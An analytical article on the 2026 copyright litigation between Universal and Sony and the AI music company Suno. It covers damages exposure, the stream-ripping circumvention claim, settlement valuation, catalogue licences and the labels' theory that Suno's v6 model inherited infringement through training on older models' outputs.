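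For recordings made before 1972, such as "Johnny B. Goode", the owner must instead have listed the recording with the Copyright Office. A use qualifies only if it happens more than 90 days after the Office indexes the list.

The labels evidently chose the works with these rules in mind. UMG and Sony Music say that Sony's staff looked up registration certificates and compared the recordings' code numbers by hand with the fingerprint results. Universal started with recordings it had already sued over in other cases and older ones it had listed with the Copyright Office. According to Suno, during the negotiations over the scan the labels also wanted it to agree in advance that an unidentified number of their works were "eligible for statutory damages", but it refused.

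Suno pleads that some registrations are invalid, but a mistake on a form often isn't enough to invalidate one. In *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022), the Supreme Court held that a registration can survive an error if the owner didn't know the facts or the law that made it wrong. Suno might do better by challenging ownership. In its June brief, it said that checking who owned the original 560 recordings was "not merely a box-ticking exercise", but the results of those checks are redacted in the public copy.

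Counting by album could reduce the number of works much more. The Copyright Act treats all the parts of a compilation as one work for statutory damages. In *Bryant v. Media Right Productions* (2010), the Second Circuit allowed only one award per album to owners who had issued their songs as albums. If each album contained ten of the 60,202 recordings, that approach would leave about 6,020 works and a maximum of $903 million. This is plausible because Universal looked for artists whose complete discographies it could include.

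Saylor would probably count individual tracks, though. The First Circuit asks whether each item has independent economic value, and people stream and buy songs individually. In *Gamma Audio & Video v. Ean-Chea* (1993), the court treated the episodes of a television series as separate works.

The labels may also have filed the second suit too late. Copyright owners have three years to sue, and the labels filed on 18 September 2026. In their May brief, they wrote that they had suspected large-scale copying when Suno launched in July 2023. Suno can argue that the three years started then and ended two months before the new suit. The labels can reply that they had only a general suspicion and couldn't confirm which recordings Suno had copied until the scan finished in January 2026. In the First Circuit, the three years start when the owner knew of the infringement or had sufficient reason to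 know, so the labels probably have the better argument.

The leaked code might help the labels. Copies that Suno made after 18 September 2023 are within the three-year limit whichever side is right, so a dated record of downloads could preserve the claims on many of the recordings. The labels would want the version in Suno's own files, which they could authenticate more easily.

### If Suno wins on fair use

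A fair use ruling for Suno would end the labels' copying claims and eliminate the $9 billion in possible damages for them, but it probably wouldn't end the circumvention claim. Section 1203 provides separate statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, and the copyright owner can receive the maximum without proving wilfulness.

If Suno circumvented YouTube's cipher once for each of the 60,202 recordings, damages would total between about $12 million and $151 million. In the first suit, the same calculation gives $112,000 to $1.4 million. Saylor would first have to find that the cipher is an access control, and the labels would have to connect each recording to a download from YouTube.

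One recording may not equal one act. Suno might have downloaded some songs more than once, while its lawyers could argue that one program working through a long list performed a single act. In the *Kurbanov* stream-ripping case, the court awarded $1,250 for each of 1,618 recordings on this claim, plus $50,000 each for infringement, but Kurbanov had stopped defending himself, so nobody contested the calculation. At $1,250 per recording, the claim in the second suit would be worth about $75 million.

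A court can also reduce or cancel the award if the defendant proves that it didn't know, and had no reason to believe, that it was violating section 1201. This defense should appeal to Suno because judges still disagree about whether the section covers free streaming. Suno would need evidence that someone at the company had considered the question.

The maximum award for circumvention is only a sixtieth of the maximum for wilful infringement, and Suno could survive paying it. The claim helps the labels mainly by giving Suno a reason to keep negotiating, since Suno can't be confident of avoiding damages even if its strongest defence succeeds.

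### How 60,000 recordings entered the case

The labels had said from the start that they would add to the 560 recordings once they saw Suno's training data. On 21 May 2026, they asked to add 61,026 more, which they described as a representative part of the millions that the scan had matched. At $150,000 each, the additional recordings raised Suno's theoretical exposure by $9.15 billion.

The timing was awkward for the labels because the deadline for amending their complaint had passed a year and a half earlier. Suno said they would need to produce proof of ownership, as well as royalty and listening figures like those they had agreed to supply from eleven streaming and social media services for the original list. The labels suggested deciding fair use first and ownership later. Suno replied that Saylor had already rejected a similar plan in October 2024, and that under the labels' proposal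 he would be giving an opinion on recordings they might not own.

Saylor refused the request on 18 August. He wrote that "the magnitude of the alleged infringement is not a defense", but that adding so many works would complicate and delay the case, and that Suno was entitled to a timely decision on fair use (Music Business Worldwide). *UMG Recordings denied bid to add 61,026 additional works to 1st suit* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World) describes a parallel lawsuit as the lesser of two unappealing options for Saylor.

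The labels filed that lawsuit a month later over 60,202 recordings, 824 fewer than they had tried to add. According to PayAuthors, nine Sony affiliates joined Universal's companies and Sony Music as plaintiffs, and the case went to Saylor. Sony had already done much the same in New York. Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music sues Udio again, asserting over 30,000 recordings* reports that Sony filed a second suit against Udio on 20 July over 30,117 recordings, three weeks after Hellerstein refused to add them to the first.

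On 30 October Suno asked Saylor to pause the new suit until he decides summary judgment in the old one. Its lawyers argued that both cases involve the same claims, facts and defences, and that he had mentioned a possible pause in August (PayAuthors). They also said Suno was preserving the relevant data. Anthropic made a similar request in March after music publishers sued it a second time (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Asks Court to Pause Music Publishers' Second Lawsuit*, 2026). Saylor had apparently not ruled on Suno's request by early December, when ChatGPT Is Eating the World's running log of the case, *UMG Recordings v. Suno*, showed no decision.

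A pause would only delay the larger claim. If Suno wins on fair use in the first suit, it would largely defeat the infringement claims in the second, because its defence would be the same. If it loses, it would face claims over 60,202 more recordings before a judge who had already rejected its main argument. The first suit, which carries a maximum of $84 million for infringement, is therefore a test case for more than a hundred times that amount.

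The ruling keeps moving further away. The deadline for summary judgment motions, originally 5 December 2025, became 14 August 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Saylor grants amended scheduling order in Suno case* (2025), and then 8 January 2027, according to the same site's *Summary judgment in UMG Recordings v. Suno pushed back* (2026). It later moved to 9 April. On 30 October Saylor changed the calendar of the first suit again:

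- 20 November 2026: fact discovery on the circumvention claim closes.
- 28 January 2027: the first expert reports are due.
- 22 June 2027: motions for summary judgment, and any other motions that could decide the case, are due.

Each side then needs time to answer the other's motions, so a decision before autumn 2027 would be quick. An appeal could add a year or more.

### What would a settlement be worth?

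Settlement leverage is the pressure a lawsuit puts on a party to settle. For a defendant, this pressure comes from the expected loss in court, legal costs, delay and the risk to its business. The expected loss is the likely award multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

The table below shows an example calculation for the second suit, using invented odds and amounts. It assumes that 50,000 of the 60,202 recordings remain in the case after the objections about ownership and registration.

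| Part of the calculation | Assumption | Cost to Suno |
|---|---|---:|
| Infringement | 40% chance of losing, then $10,000 per recording | $200 million |
| Circumvention | 40% chance of losing, then $1,000 per recording | $20 million |
| Legal costs | Through trial and appeal | $30 million |
| Delay and business risk | Partners and investors hesitate, or a judge restricts a model | $50 million |
| **Total** | | **$300 million** |

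On these assumptions, Suno would be better off settling for anything below $300 million. If the labels also expected to spend $30 million, they would be better off accepting anything above $190 million, which is the expected award of $220 million minus their costs. A deal would be possible between those two figures.

In practice, neither side would decide based on the average alone. A 40% chance of owing $500 million is frightening for a company of Suno's size, so Suno might pay more than $300 million to remove it. The labels have to consider other AI companies. Losing on fair use would make it harder to charge any of them for training, and a cheap settlement with Suno would give them all a low price to cite in their own negotiations.

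The expected award in the example also depends heavily on the number of works listed. With 560 recordings instead of 50,000, the expected award for both claims falls from $220 million to about $2.5 million, less than the legal fees. In May, CMU (2026), a music industry news service, suggested that the labels might never need to prove they own all the added recordings if the threat of multi-billion-dollar damages pushed Suno and Udio into deals.

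If the leaked proxies and file dates made a jury more likely to find wilfulness and raised the average award from $10,000 to $12,000, the expected loss would rise by $40 million. If the code only contained what the labels had already learned in discovery, the expected loss would not change. The second case seems closer to the truth for Universal and Sony, though a few badly timed downloads could change that.

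Suno's ability to pay also limits what the labels could collect. Investors valued the whole company at $5.4 billion in June, so a $9 billion judgment would bankrupt it long before the labels received the money. The threat of a large judgment is real, but beyond a certain point, increasing the amount adds little to it.

### Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement

The obvious benchmark is Anthropic's September 2025 settlement with authors, in which it agreed to pay $1.5 billion for roughly 480,000 books, or about $3,000 each. That is four times the statutory minimum and 2% of the maximum for wilful infringement. At the same rate, Suno would pay $1.7 million for the 560 recordings and about $181 million for the 60,202.

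Registration also had a large effect on that settlement. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, but many were duplicates, and the deal covered only books that met certain conditions, including timely registration with the Copyright Office.

$3,000 might be too much for Suno for several reasons. Anthropic settled after Alsup had ruled that fair use didn't cover its pirated library, with a class of authors already certified and a trial months away. No US judge has found against Suno on fair use or circumvention. The labels also put their music on YouTube themselves, whereas the authors had never agreed to the pirate libraries. Anthropic was also much richer, as investors had just valued it at $183 billion. The settlement cost it less than 1% of its value, while $181 million would be more than 3% of Suno's.

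The labels could just as easily argue that $3,000 is too little. Their lists include some of the world's most valuable recordings, and Suno's songs compete with music more directly than Claude competes with novels. In a lawsuit against Anthropic, their publishing affiliates Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell have already called the $1.5 billion settlement a "cost of doing business" and too small to deter a company that expected to be worth $2 trillion (Hong).

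A deal with Universal or Sony would also have to cover different things from Anthropic's settlement. Anthropic paid for past downloads and got no permission to train on the authors' books in future. The labels would presumably want continuing payments and some control over what happens to the songs Suno generates. A published figure for such a deal could therefore be part compensation and part licence fee, and dividing it by the number of recordings wouldn't show what either side thought the lawsuit was worth.

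The Anthropic settlement influenced at least the timing of the labels' case. The labels had known since May 2025 that Suno downloaded from YouTube, but they didn't ask to add the stream-ripping claim until September, weeks after Anthropic agreed to pay. Music Business Worldwide called the claim "inspired by" that payout.

### Did the leak change the bargaining?

Suno was already under most of this pressure before 404 Media's article. The labels finished the fingerprint scan in January 2026, and the $9 billion figure followed from their request in May. Warner settled in November 2025, the same month as the breach and eight months before the public heard about the stolen code. No source suggests that Warner knew about the breach.

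Universal and Sony were also negotiating with Suno, but in April 2026 the Financial Times reported that Universal's talks had made little substantive progress and that Sony hadn't reached a deal. The companies objected to Suno's plans for distributing AI-generated songs. A person involved told the newspaper, "There is no path forward with the current proposal," according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno's licensing talks with major labels in limbo with 'no path forward'*. So the reported obstacle was control over the output, and the leak doesn't affect that.

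The labels were also bargaining without knowing what Warner had received in its settlement. They asked the court for the terms, but Magistrate Judge Levenson refused on 6 April. Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Sony seek to add 61,000 copyrighted works to Suno lawsuit* (2026) quotes the judge's view that litigation settlements have "little persuasive bearing" on what a licensing market looks like. The labels objected that the deal was a forward-looking commercial arrangement.

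Investors kept funding Suno despite the lawsuits. It raised $250 million at a $2.45 billion valuation in November 2025, and in June 2026 its chief executive announced another $400 million at more than twice that valuation (Shulman (2026), in *The Next Chapter for Suno*). By then, investors could read Suno's admission about tens of millions of recordings and the labels' request to add 61,026. But they may not have known what was in the stolen code, so the June valuation doesn't show how they would have reacted to it. Suno has not announced a new funding round since July.

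Music Business Worldwide's *On… Suno, Songkick, and a Reddit Revolt* estimated that Suno had set aside at most $50 million of the 2025 round for data and partnerships, and said this was unlikely to cover settlements with all three majors. With the money it had after June, Suno could afford either a much larger payment or continued litigation. It also had more than 2 million subscribers and over $300 million in annual recurring revenue as of February, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026).

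Two days after the leak became public, Fortune published *The VC betting $5.4 billion that Suno is the future of music* (Lazarus, 2026), an interview with Amy Wu Martin, whose firm Menlo Ventures had invested in both rounds. Lazarus asked her what would happen if Suno lost in court and had to share its income with the music industry. She declined to discuss it, saying only that there were "a lot of conversations in the works", and didn't say with whom. Lazarus doesn't mention the leak.

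Suno had not announced a settlement with Universal or Sony by early December 2026. If one comes, the leak's earlier date won't show that it was the cause, because several other things happened within about nine weeks of it. GEMA won in Munich on 31 July. Copyhype's *Friday's Endnotes* (2026) relayed reports that the German judges had also considered US law and thought that the training wasn't fair use, though Saylor is free to ignore that opinion. He allowed the circumvention claim on 18 August, and the second suit followed a month later. Any of these gives Suno a stronger reason to settle with the labels than a list of datasets does. A fair use ruling would matter even more. Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future* expects it to change both sides' leverage.

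The leak's clearest financial effect comes from the music publishers who cited it. Suno could owe up to $75 million in statutory damages for infringement of the 500 compositions on Round Hill's initial list, and up to another $157.5 million for Reservoir's 1,050. Both publishers might have sued anyway, but 404 Media's article gave them details to put in their complaints. Their cases also make a deal with the labels less valuable to Suno, because Universal and Sony can release only their own claims. ChatGPT Is Eating the World counted nine music lawsuits pending against Suno in three federal courts as of the start of December, only two of them brought by the labels.

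## Whether licensed catalogues settle the old claims

Warner's settlement ended Warner's part in the first suit but didn't affect Universal's and Sony's claims. Suno has since licensed music from two more companies and replaced its old models with a new family called v6, which it says it trained without data from Universal or Sony. If so, the labels may have less to object to from September 2026 onward, but Suno still faces claims over copies it made in 2023.

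### Release, licence, retirement and retraining

A release is a promise to give up claims over past conduct, while a licence is permission, usually for future conduct. Retirement means withdrawing an old model from service. Retraining from scratch means training a new model without starting from the old one's parameters.

| Step | Whom it binds | Effect on Universal's and Sony's claims |
|---|---|---|
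| Release of past claims | The company that signs it, here Warner | None |
| Licence for future training | Suno and the company that grants it | None directly, though the labels can cite it as evidence of a market |
| Retiring the old models | Suno, if it promised this in a contract | Ends the old models' public use but leaves the past copying |
| Retraining from scratch | Nobody | May keep the new model out of the dispute, depending on its training data |

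Suppose Suno copied one Warner recording and one Sony recording in 2023. Warner's release ends the dispute over the first. Sony can still sue over the second, even if Suno has stopped using the recording and switched off the model trained on it, because any infringement happened when Suno made the copy.

A licence also covers only the rights the licensor controls. Warner may own a recording of a song whose composition belongs to Round Hill or another publisher, and training on that recording copies both. Suno would then also need the publisher's permission or a successful fair use defence. In *Davis v. Blige* (2007), the Second Circuit held that one co-owner of a song couldn't end another's existing infringement claim by transferring rights retroactively.

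One of Suno's defences to the second suit is that it had a licence, although PayAuthors doesn't report which one. A deal with Warner can't license recordings that belong only to Universal or Sony.

### What Warner and Suno agreed in November 2025

Warner and Suno announced a settlement and a partnership together. The Warner companies formally left the case in January 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Sony seek to add 61000 copyrighted works to Suno lawsuit*. Warner and Suno have not published the contract, so outsiders do not know the wording of the release of claims or what Suno paid.

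According to the companies' statement in Barchart's *Warner Music Group and Suno Forge Groundbreaking Partnership*, Suno would launch licensed models in 2026 and phase out its existing ones when the new models arrived. Free users would be able to play and share their songs but not download them. Paying subscribers would get a monthly download allowance and could buy more downloads. Suno also bought Songkick, Warner's concert-listings service.

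Suno kept offering the old models for more than nine months after the announcement. Warner presumably agreed to that, since the announcement tied the old models' withdrawal to the launch of their replacements. The Next Web's *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* describes the withdrawal as a commitment in the settlement, so Warner could enforce it if Suno failed to comply. Universal and Sony ordinarily couldn't, because they aren't parties to the settlement.

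Warner's promises about artists' consent are narrower than a right to refuse everything. Warner promised artists "full control" of any use of their voices or music in AI songs, according to Engadget's *Suno trained its v6 AI music models*. But the opt-in products that Suno describes are a later phase, in which fans could remix the work of artists who agree to take part.

Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, said Warner decided which music to hand over for training. *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* (Boisvert, 2026) notes that neither company disclosed how many songs this involved or whether artists could opt out. A Warner artist might therefore be able to refuse a remix feature but have had no say in whether Suno trained v6 on their records.

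### The deals with BMG and Believe

Suno signed two more catalogue deals in the weeks before it launched v6. One was with BMG, a German company that owns both recordings and compositions. The other, announced on 8 September 2026, was with Believe, a French distributor that owns TuneCore, which independent musicians use to release their songs.

Believe had blocked distribution of music made with Suno as recently as April, according to Axios. Under the new deal, songs made with Suno can become eligible for release through Believe and TuneCore.

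Believe has been clearer than Warner about consent, saying that "artists who consent to participate will be compensated" (quoted in Complete Music Update, *Suno unveils upgrade developed with “music industry partners”*, 2026). The same article suggests that Universal hasn't followed because it prefers a "walled garden", a service where fans can remix participating artists' tracks but can't take the results elsewhere. Udio won Universal over by agreeing to replace its general song generator with a service of that kind, whereas Suno wants to offer both.

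### What Suno says about v6

Suno launched v6 on 9 September 2026 and said it was retiring all its earlier models the same day. V6 comes as a main model, a less predictable version called v6-wild, and v6-mini, which is available to free users.

Brody gave the fullest account of v6's training in Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026). He said Suno had trained the model "entirely from scratch" on different data than it used for earlier models, and that the new data "doesn't include data from Universal or Sony". He named licensed music and user data as sources, along with what the team had learned about what users want.

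Suno had apparently agreed to a narrower plan, which was to train its new models only on licensed songs. The host of a Billboard interview with Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, said early in 2026 that Suno would relaunch its models this way. Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026) also describes a promise to build the new model on fully licensed material. Using user data needn't contradict this if the data consists of clicks and ratings, but it might if the data includes songs that the old models generated.

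Suno told Music Business Worldwide that it meant preference data, not audio that users had uploaded. Suno generates two versions of each song and records signals about which one the user prefers. That explanation rules out a guitar part that a user recorded at home and uploaded, but it doesn't clearly rule out the two generated songs.

Under Suno's terms of service, users grant it a perpetual licence to improve its models with their "Content", which the terms define to include the songs that Suno generates. The terms don't show that Suno has used the songs this way. Users also can't give Suno permission on behalf of a record label.

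When asked how v6 could be better without Universal's and Sony's recordings, Brody said that much of what improves a model isn't the training data. The labels could use that remark to argue that Suno never needed their recordings, so it had little excuse for copying them. Suno could answer that its service would have competed with their music anyway, so copying those particular recordings did little extra harm. But v6 shows what Suno could do without the labels' music only if it didn't learn from models trained on that music, and the labels say it did.

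### What the September complaint alleges

The labels made the accusation about v6 in their second suit, filed on 18 September 2026. They amended their complaint in the first suit on 25 August, two weeks before v6 came out.

Summaries of the September complaint give two different impressions of what the case is about. PayAuthors lists the same three claims as the first suit, two for infringement and one for circumvention, and doesn't mention v6. Campbell leads with the new models and the "roundabout way" in which Suno allegedly trained them on unlicensed music.

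*Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell* (Schwarzkopp, 2026), in the German trade magazine MusikWoche, gives the most detailed account of the v6 allegations. It reports that the labels call v6 "the fruit of the same poisoned tree" and accuse Suno of using knowledge distillation, which trains a new model to reproduce what an earlier one learned. They say value passed from their recordings into the old models, then into the songs those models generated, and then into v6.

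葉 (2026), in *唱片巨頭再告 Suno AI 侵權 批其新模型為「毒樹之果」*, reports the same theory and says the labels accuse Suno of laundering the infringement. Begeek's *Suno pensait avoir blindé son IA musicale, Sony et UMG ripostent* (2026) traces the theory to Suno's public statement that v6 also learned from users' interactions with the service. The labels took "interactions" to mean the old models' songs as well as users' preferences.

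These accounts are compatible. The labels apparently present v6 as a continuation of the copying they are suing over, covered by the two infringement claims rather than a separate fourth one. They don't seem to allege that Suno trained v6 directly on the 60,202 recordings. Their list wouldn't prove that, because it comes from a fingerprint scan that ended in January 2026, eight months before v6 launched.

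Suno called the accusations fundamentally flawed in fact and in law. It said it trained v6 on licensed content, on interactions that included its community's contributions and preference signals, and on what its team had learned. Schwarzkopp (2026), in *Suno wehrt sich medial gegen neue Klage der Majors*, takes this as confirmation that Suno trained v6 on the outputs of its older models.

That reading is plausible but goes a little beyond the statement, because a "contribution" could be a prompt or a set of lyrics rather than a finished song. Begeek's French version refers to the community's "créations", which sounds more like songs. Either word covers more than the preference data Suno described when it launched v6, so the labels have good reason to demand the list of files.

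### How a new model can inherit from an old one

The most direct method is to copy the old model's parameters and continue training. The new model may then keep much of what the old one learned, even if every new recording is licensed. If Brody's statement that Suno trained v6 from scratch is accurate, Suno did not use this method for v6.

Suno could also train a new model from scratch on songs generated by its old models. Billboard cites an investor presentation that put Suno's output at 7 million songs a day. At three minutes each, that would be 350,000 hours of audio a day, nearly as much as the 381,813 hours in all nine leaked datasets. If an old model had learned from Universal's catalogue how a soul ballad usually builds to its chorus, a new model could learn it from the old model's ballads without processing any of Universal's recordings.

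Knowledge distillation can transfer more than that. Suppose a model builds audio from short fragments and estimates, at each step, how likely every possible next fragment is. The finished song contains only the fragments the model chose. In one form of distillation, engineers also train a new model on the probabilities of the fragments the first model didn't choose, so the new model learns more from each second of audio. Engineers sometimes also use the term for any training on another model's outputs, so the labels' accusation could describe either method, and the published summaries don't specify which.

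Preference data means little without the songs that users compared. Engineers commonly use these users' choices to train a second program that scores new songs, and that program may have to process the compared songs to learn what people liked about them. Suno might instead have kept only general findings, such as that listeners prefer clearer vocals. Axios reports that v6 incorporated "technical and preference learnings" from earlier models, which could mean either.

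Finally, Suno's engineers know more than they did in 2023 about how to design a model and filter its data. Copyright protects expression, not methods, so the labels are unlikely to succeed in a claim over that knowledge, even if the engineers gained it while working with disputed recordings.

The leaked code can't show which of these things happened. It dates from 2023 and 2024, and the hacker took it in November 2025, ten months before Suno released v6. 404 Media described the sources of earlier training data, which may help show what the old models learned from. The evidence about v6 would be in Suno's newer training records.

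The labels may have to wait for those records. Suno launched v6 three weeks before the main deadline for fact discovery in the first suit, and it has asked Saylor to pause the second suit.

### Does training on old outputs infringe?

For the labels to show that v6 infringes because of what it inherited, they need four premises:

1. Suno infringed the labels' copyrights when it built the old models.
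2. Suno trained v6 on those models' outputs, or distilled v6 from them in some other way.
3. What passed to v6 included sounds from the labels' recordings, not just musical patterns.
4. Making or using v6 therefore reproduced or adapted those recordings without permission.

The first premise depends on fair use. If Saylor decides that training the old models was fair use, the labels would need an objection to v6 that doesn't rely on that training being infringement. He won't decide that before the summary judgment motions of 2027.

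The second question is factual, and Suno's own records should be enough to answer it. Some use of old outputs is fairly likely given Suno's public statements, but those statements don't prove distillation.

The third premise is the weakest. The labels have said they aren't currently alleging that Suno's outputs infringe, and Music Business Worldwide reports that Suno pointed this out in its September answer. If an old Suno song contains none of the sounds on a Universal record, copying that song into v6's training data doesn't copy the Universal record. The labels describe a transfer of value. That may be a fair description of the economics, but copyright doesn't give them a right to everything valuable someone learns from a recording.

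Section 114(b) makes this especially difficult for record companies. Its words "directly or indirectly" mean that Suno couldn't escape liability by copying the original sounds from an intermediate file, but the copy must still contain those sounds. The same section limits the right to make adaptations, known as derivative works, to those that rearrange, remix or otherwise alter the actual sounds, so the right doesn't cover a new performance in the same style.

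The labels could repair the third premise by finding old outputs that contain parts of their recordings and showing that Suno used those outputs to train v6. The Suno song that opens with CashMoneyAP's producer tag is the kind of example they would need, if the tag is the original audio and not an imitation. They could also try to make v6 produce the same tag.

Or they could argue that the old model is a copy because its parameters store parts of some recordings, and that distillation carried those parts into the new one. The Munich court accepted that Suno's model stored the songs in GEMA's case, but that case concerned compositions and was decided under German law. The labels would have to prove that parts of particular recordings were still stored after both rounds of training. If they proved this, the fourth premise would be much easier to establish, although Suno could still plead fair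 use for v6.

The poisoned tree metaphor comes from American criminal procedure, where a court may exclude evidence police found by following up an unlawful search. Copyright has no general rule that everything built using an infringing copy is also infringing.

Courts have narrower remedies for an infringer's gains. Section 504(b) lets a copyright owner claim profits attributable to the infringement, which could include some of v6's revenue if the labels proved the connection. The labels would have to give up statutory damages to claim those profits. Section 503 lets a judge order the destruction of infringing copies and of articles used to reproduce them, but it isn't obvious that this covers a model that can't reproduce the labels' recordings.

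Regulators have gone further under other laws. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete facial recognition models developed with users' photos, as part of a settlement over alleged deception. The labels could ask Saylor for something similar, but they would need a basis for it in copyright law.

On the public evidence, the labels have a weaker case that v6 infringes their recordings than that the old models did. They may not need to win that argument, because even if v6 contains none of their recordings, they can argue that the original copying still harms them by having helped Suno build another competitor.

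### What the licences prove in court

Schwarzkopp reports that the labels cite Suno's agreements with Warner, BMG and Believe as proof of a market for licences to train AI on music. This supports their claim that Suno's unlicensed copying cost them fees, which matters under the fourth fair use factor.

The BMG and Believe deals are better examples than Warner's in one respect, because neither company appears to have had a case pending against Suno, while Warner's deal also ended a lawsuit. But both companies signed after Suno had spent two years in court, so fear of litigation may still have influenced Suno. Their deals also reflect what rights were worth in 2026, when Suno was far larger than when it collected its original training data.

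Suno can point out that the agreements cover much more than training. Brody told Axios that it was wrong to see the Warner partnership as "a deal about the data", and Suno's partners get a share of its revenue and a role in future products. If Warner accepted one price for all of this, it is hard to tell how much of it was for training. But Brody also referred to "data that's been licensed to train on", so Suno can hardly deny that training rights were part of the deal.

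Under Rule 408 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party can't use a settlement to prove that a disputed claim was valid or how much it was worth, though a judge may admit it for another purpose. The labels might therefore be able to use the Warner deal to show that a market exists, but not to argue that Suno must have infringed because it paid Warner. In *Campbell*, the Supreme Court similarly refused to hold an earlier request for permission against 2 Live Crew, which might have asked only to avoid a lawsuit.

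Suno's retirement of its old models is ambiguous for the same reason. Begeek suggests that Suno knows which models are easiest to sell, and a juror might suspect that it withdrew the others because they were unlawful. But Suno had promised Warner that it would withdraw them, and companies often replace older software. Rule 407 also stops a party from using later precautions to prove culpable conduct. Courts usually apply it to accidents and defective products, so Suno would have to persuade Saylor that it covers a retrained music model.

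### The musicians' union against Warner and Universal

The American Federation of Musicians, a union for professional instrumentalists, has sued Warner and Universal over their deals with AI companies. Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026) reports that the union accuses the labels of licensing its members' performances for AI training without their consent and keeping the resulting settlement money instead of sharing it.

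Universal has settled with Udio but not with Suno, so its part of the dispute is about money from Udio. Warner has made deals with both companies.

If the union wins only its claim for money, Suno's licence should be unaffected, because that claim concerns how Warner divides its income. The complaint about consent could matter more to Suno. A label can't license rights it doesn't hold, so a finding that Warner needed the musicians' permission might mean Suno lacks the rights to some recordings it believes it has cleared. The union would probably have to find that requirement in its members' contracts, since record companies usually acquire the copyright in what session musicians play.

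Warner's chief executive said in September that its "artists and songwriters" would share in the revenue from Suno's paying subscribers, Axios reports. That may not include a violinist who was paid for one afternoon in the studio. Suno has left that to the rightsholders, who Brody said are responsible for working out how to distribute their share.
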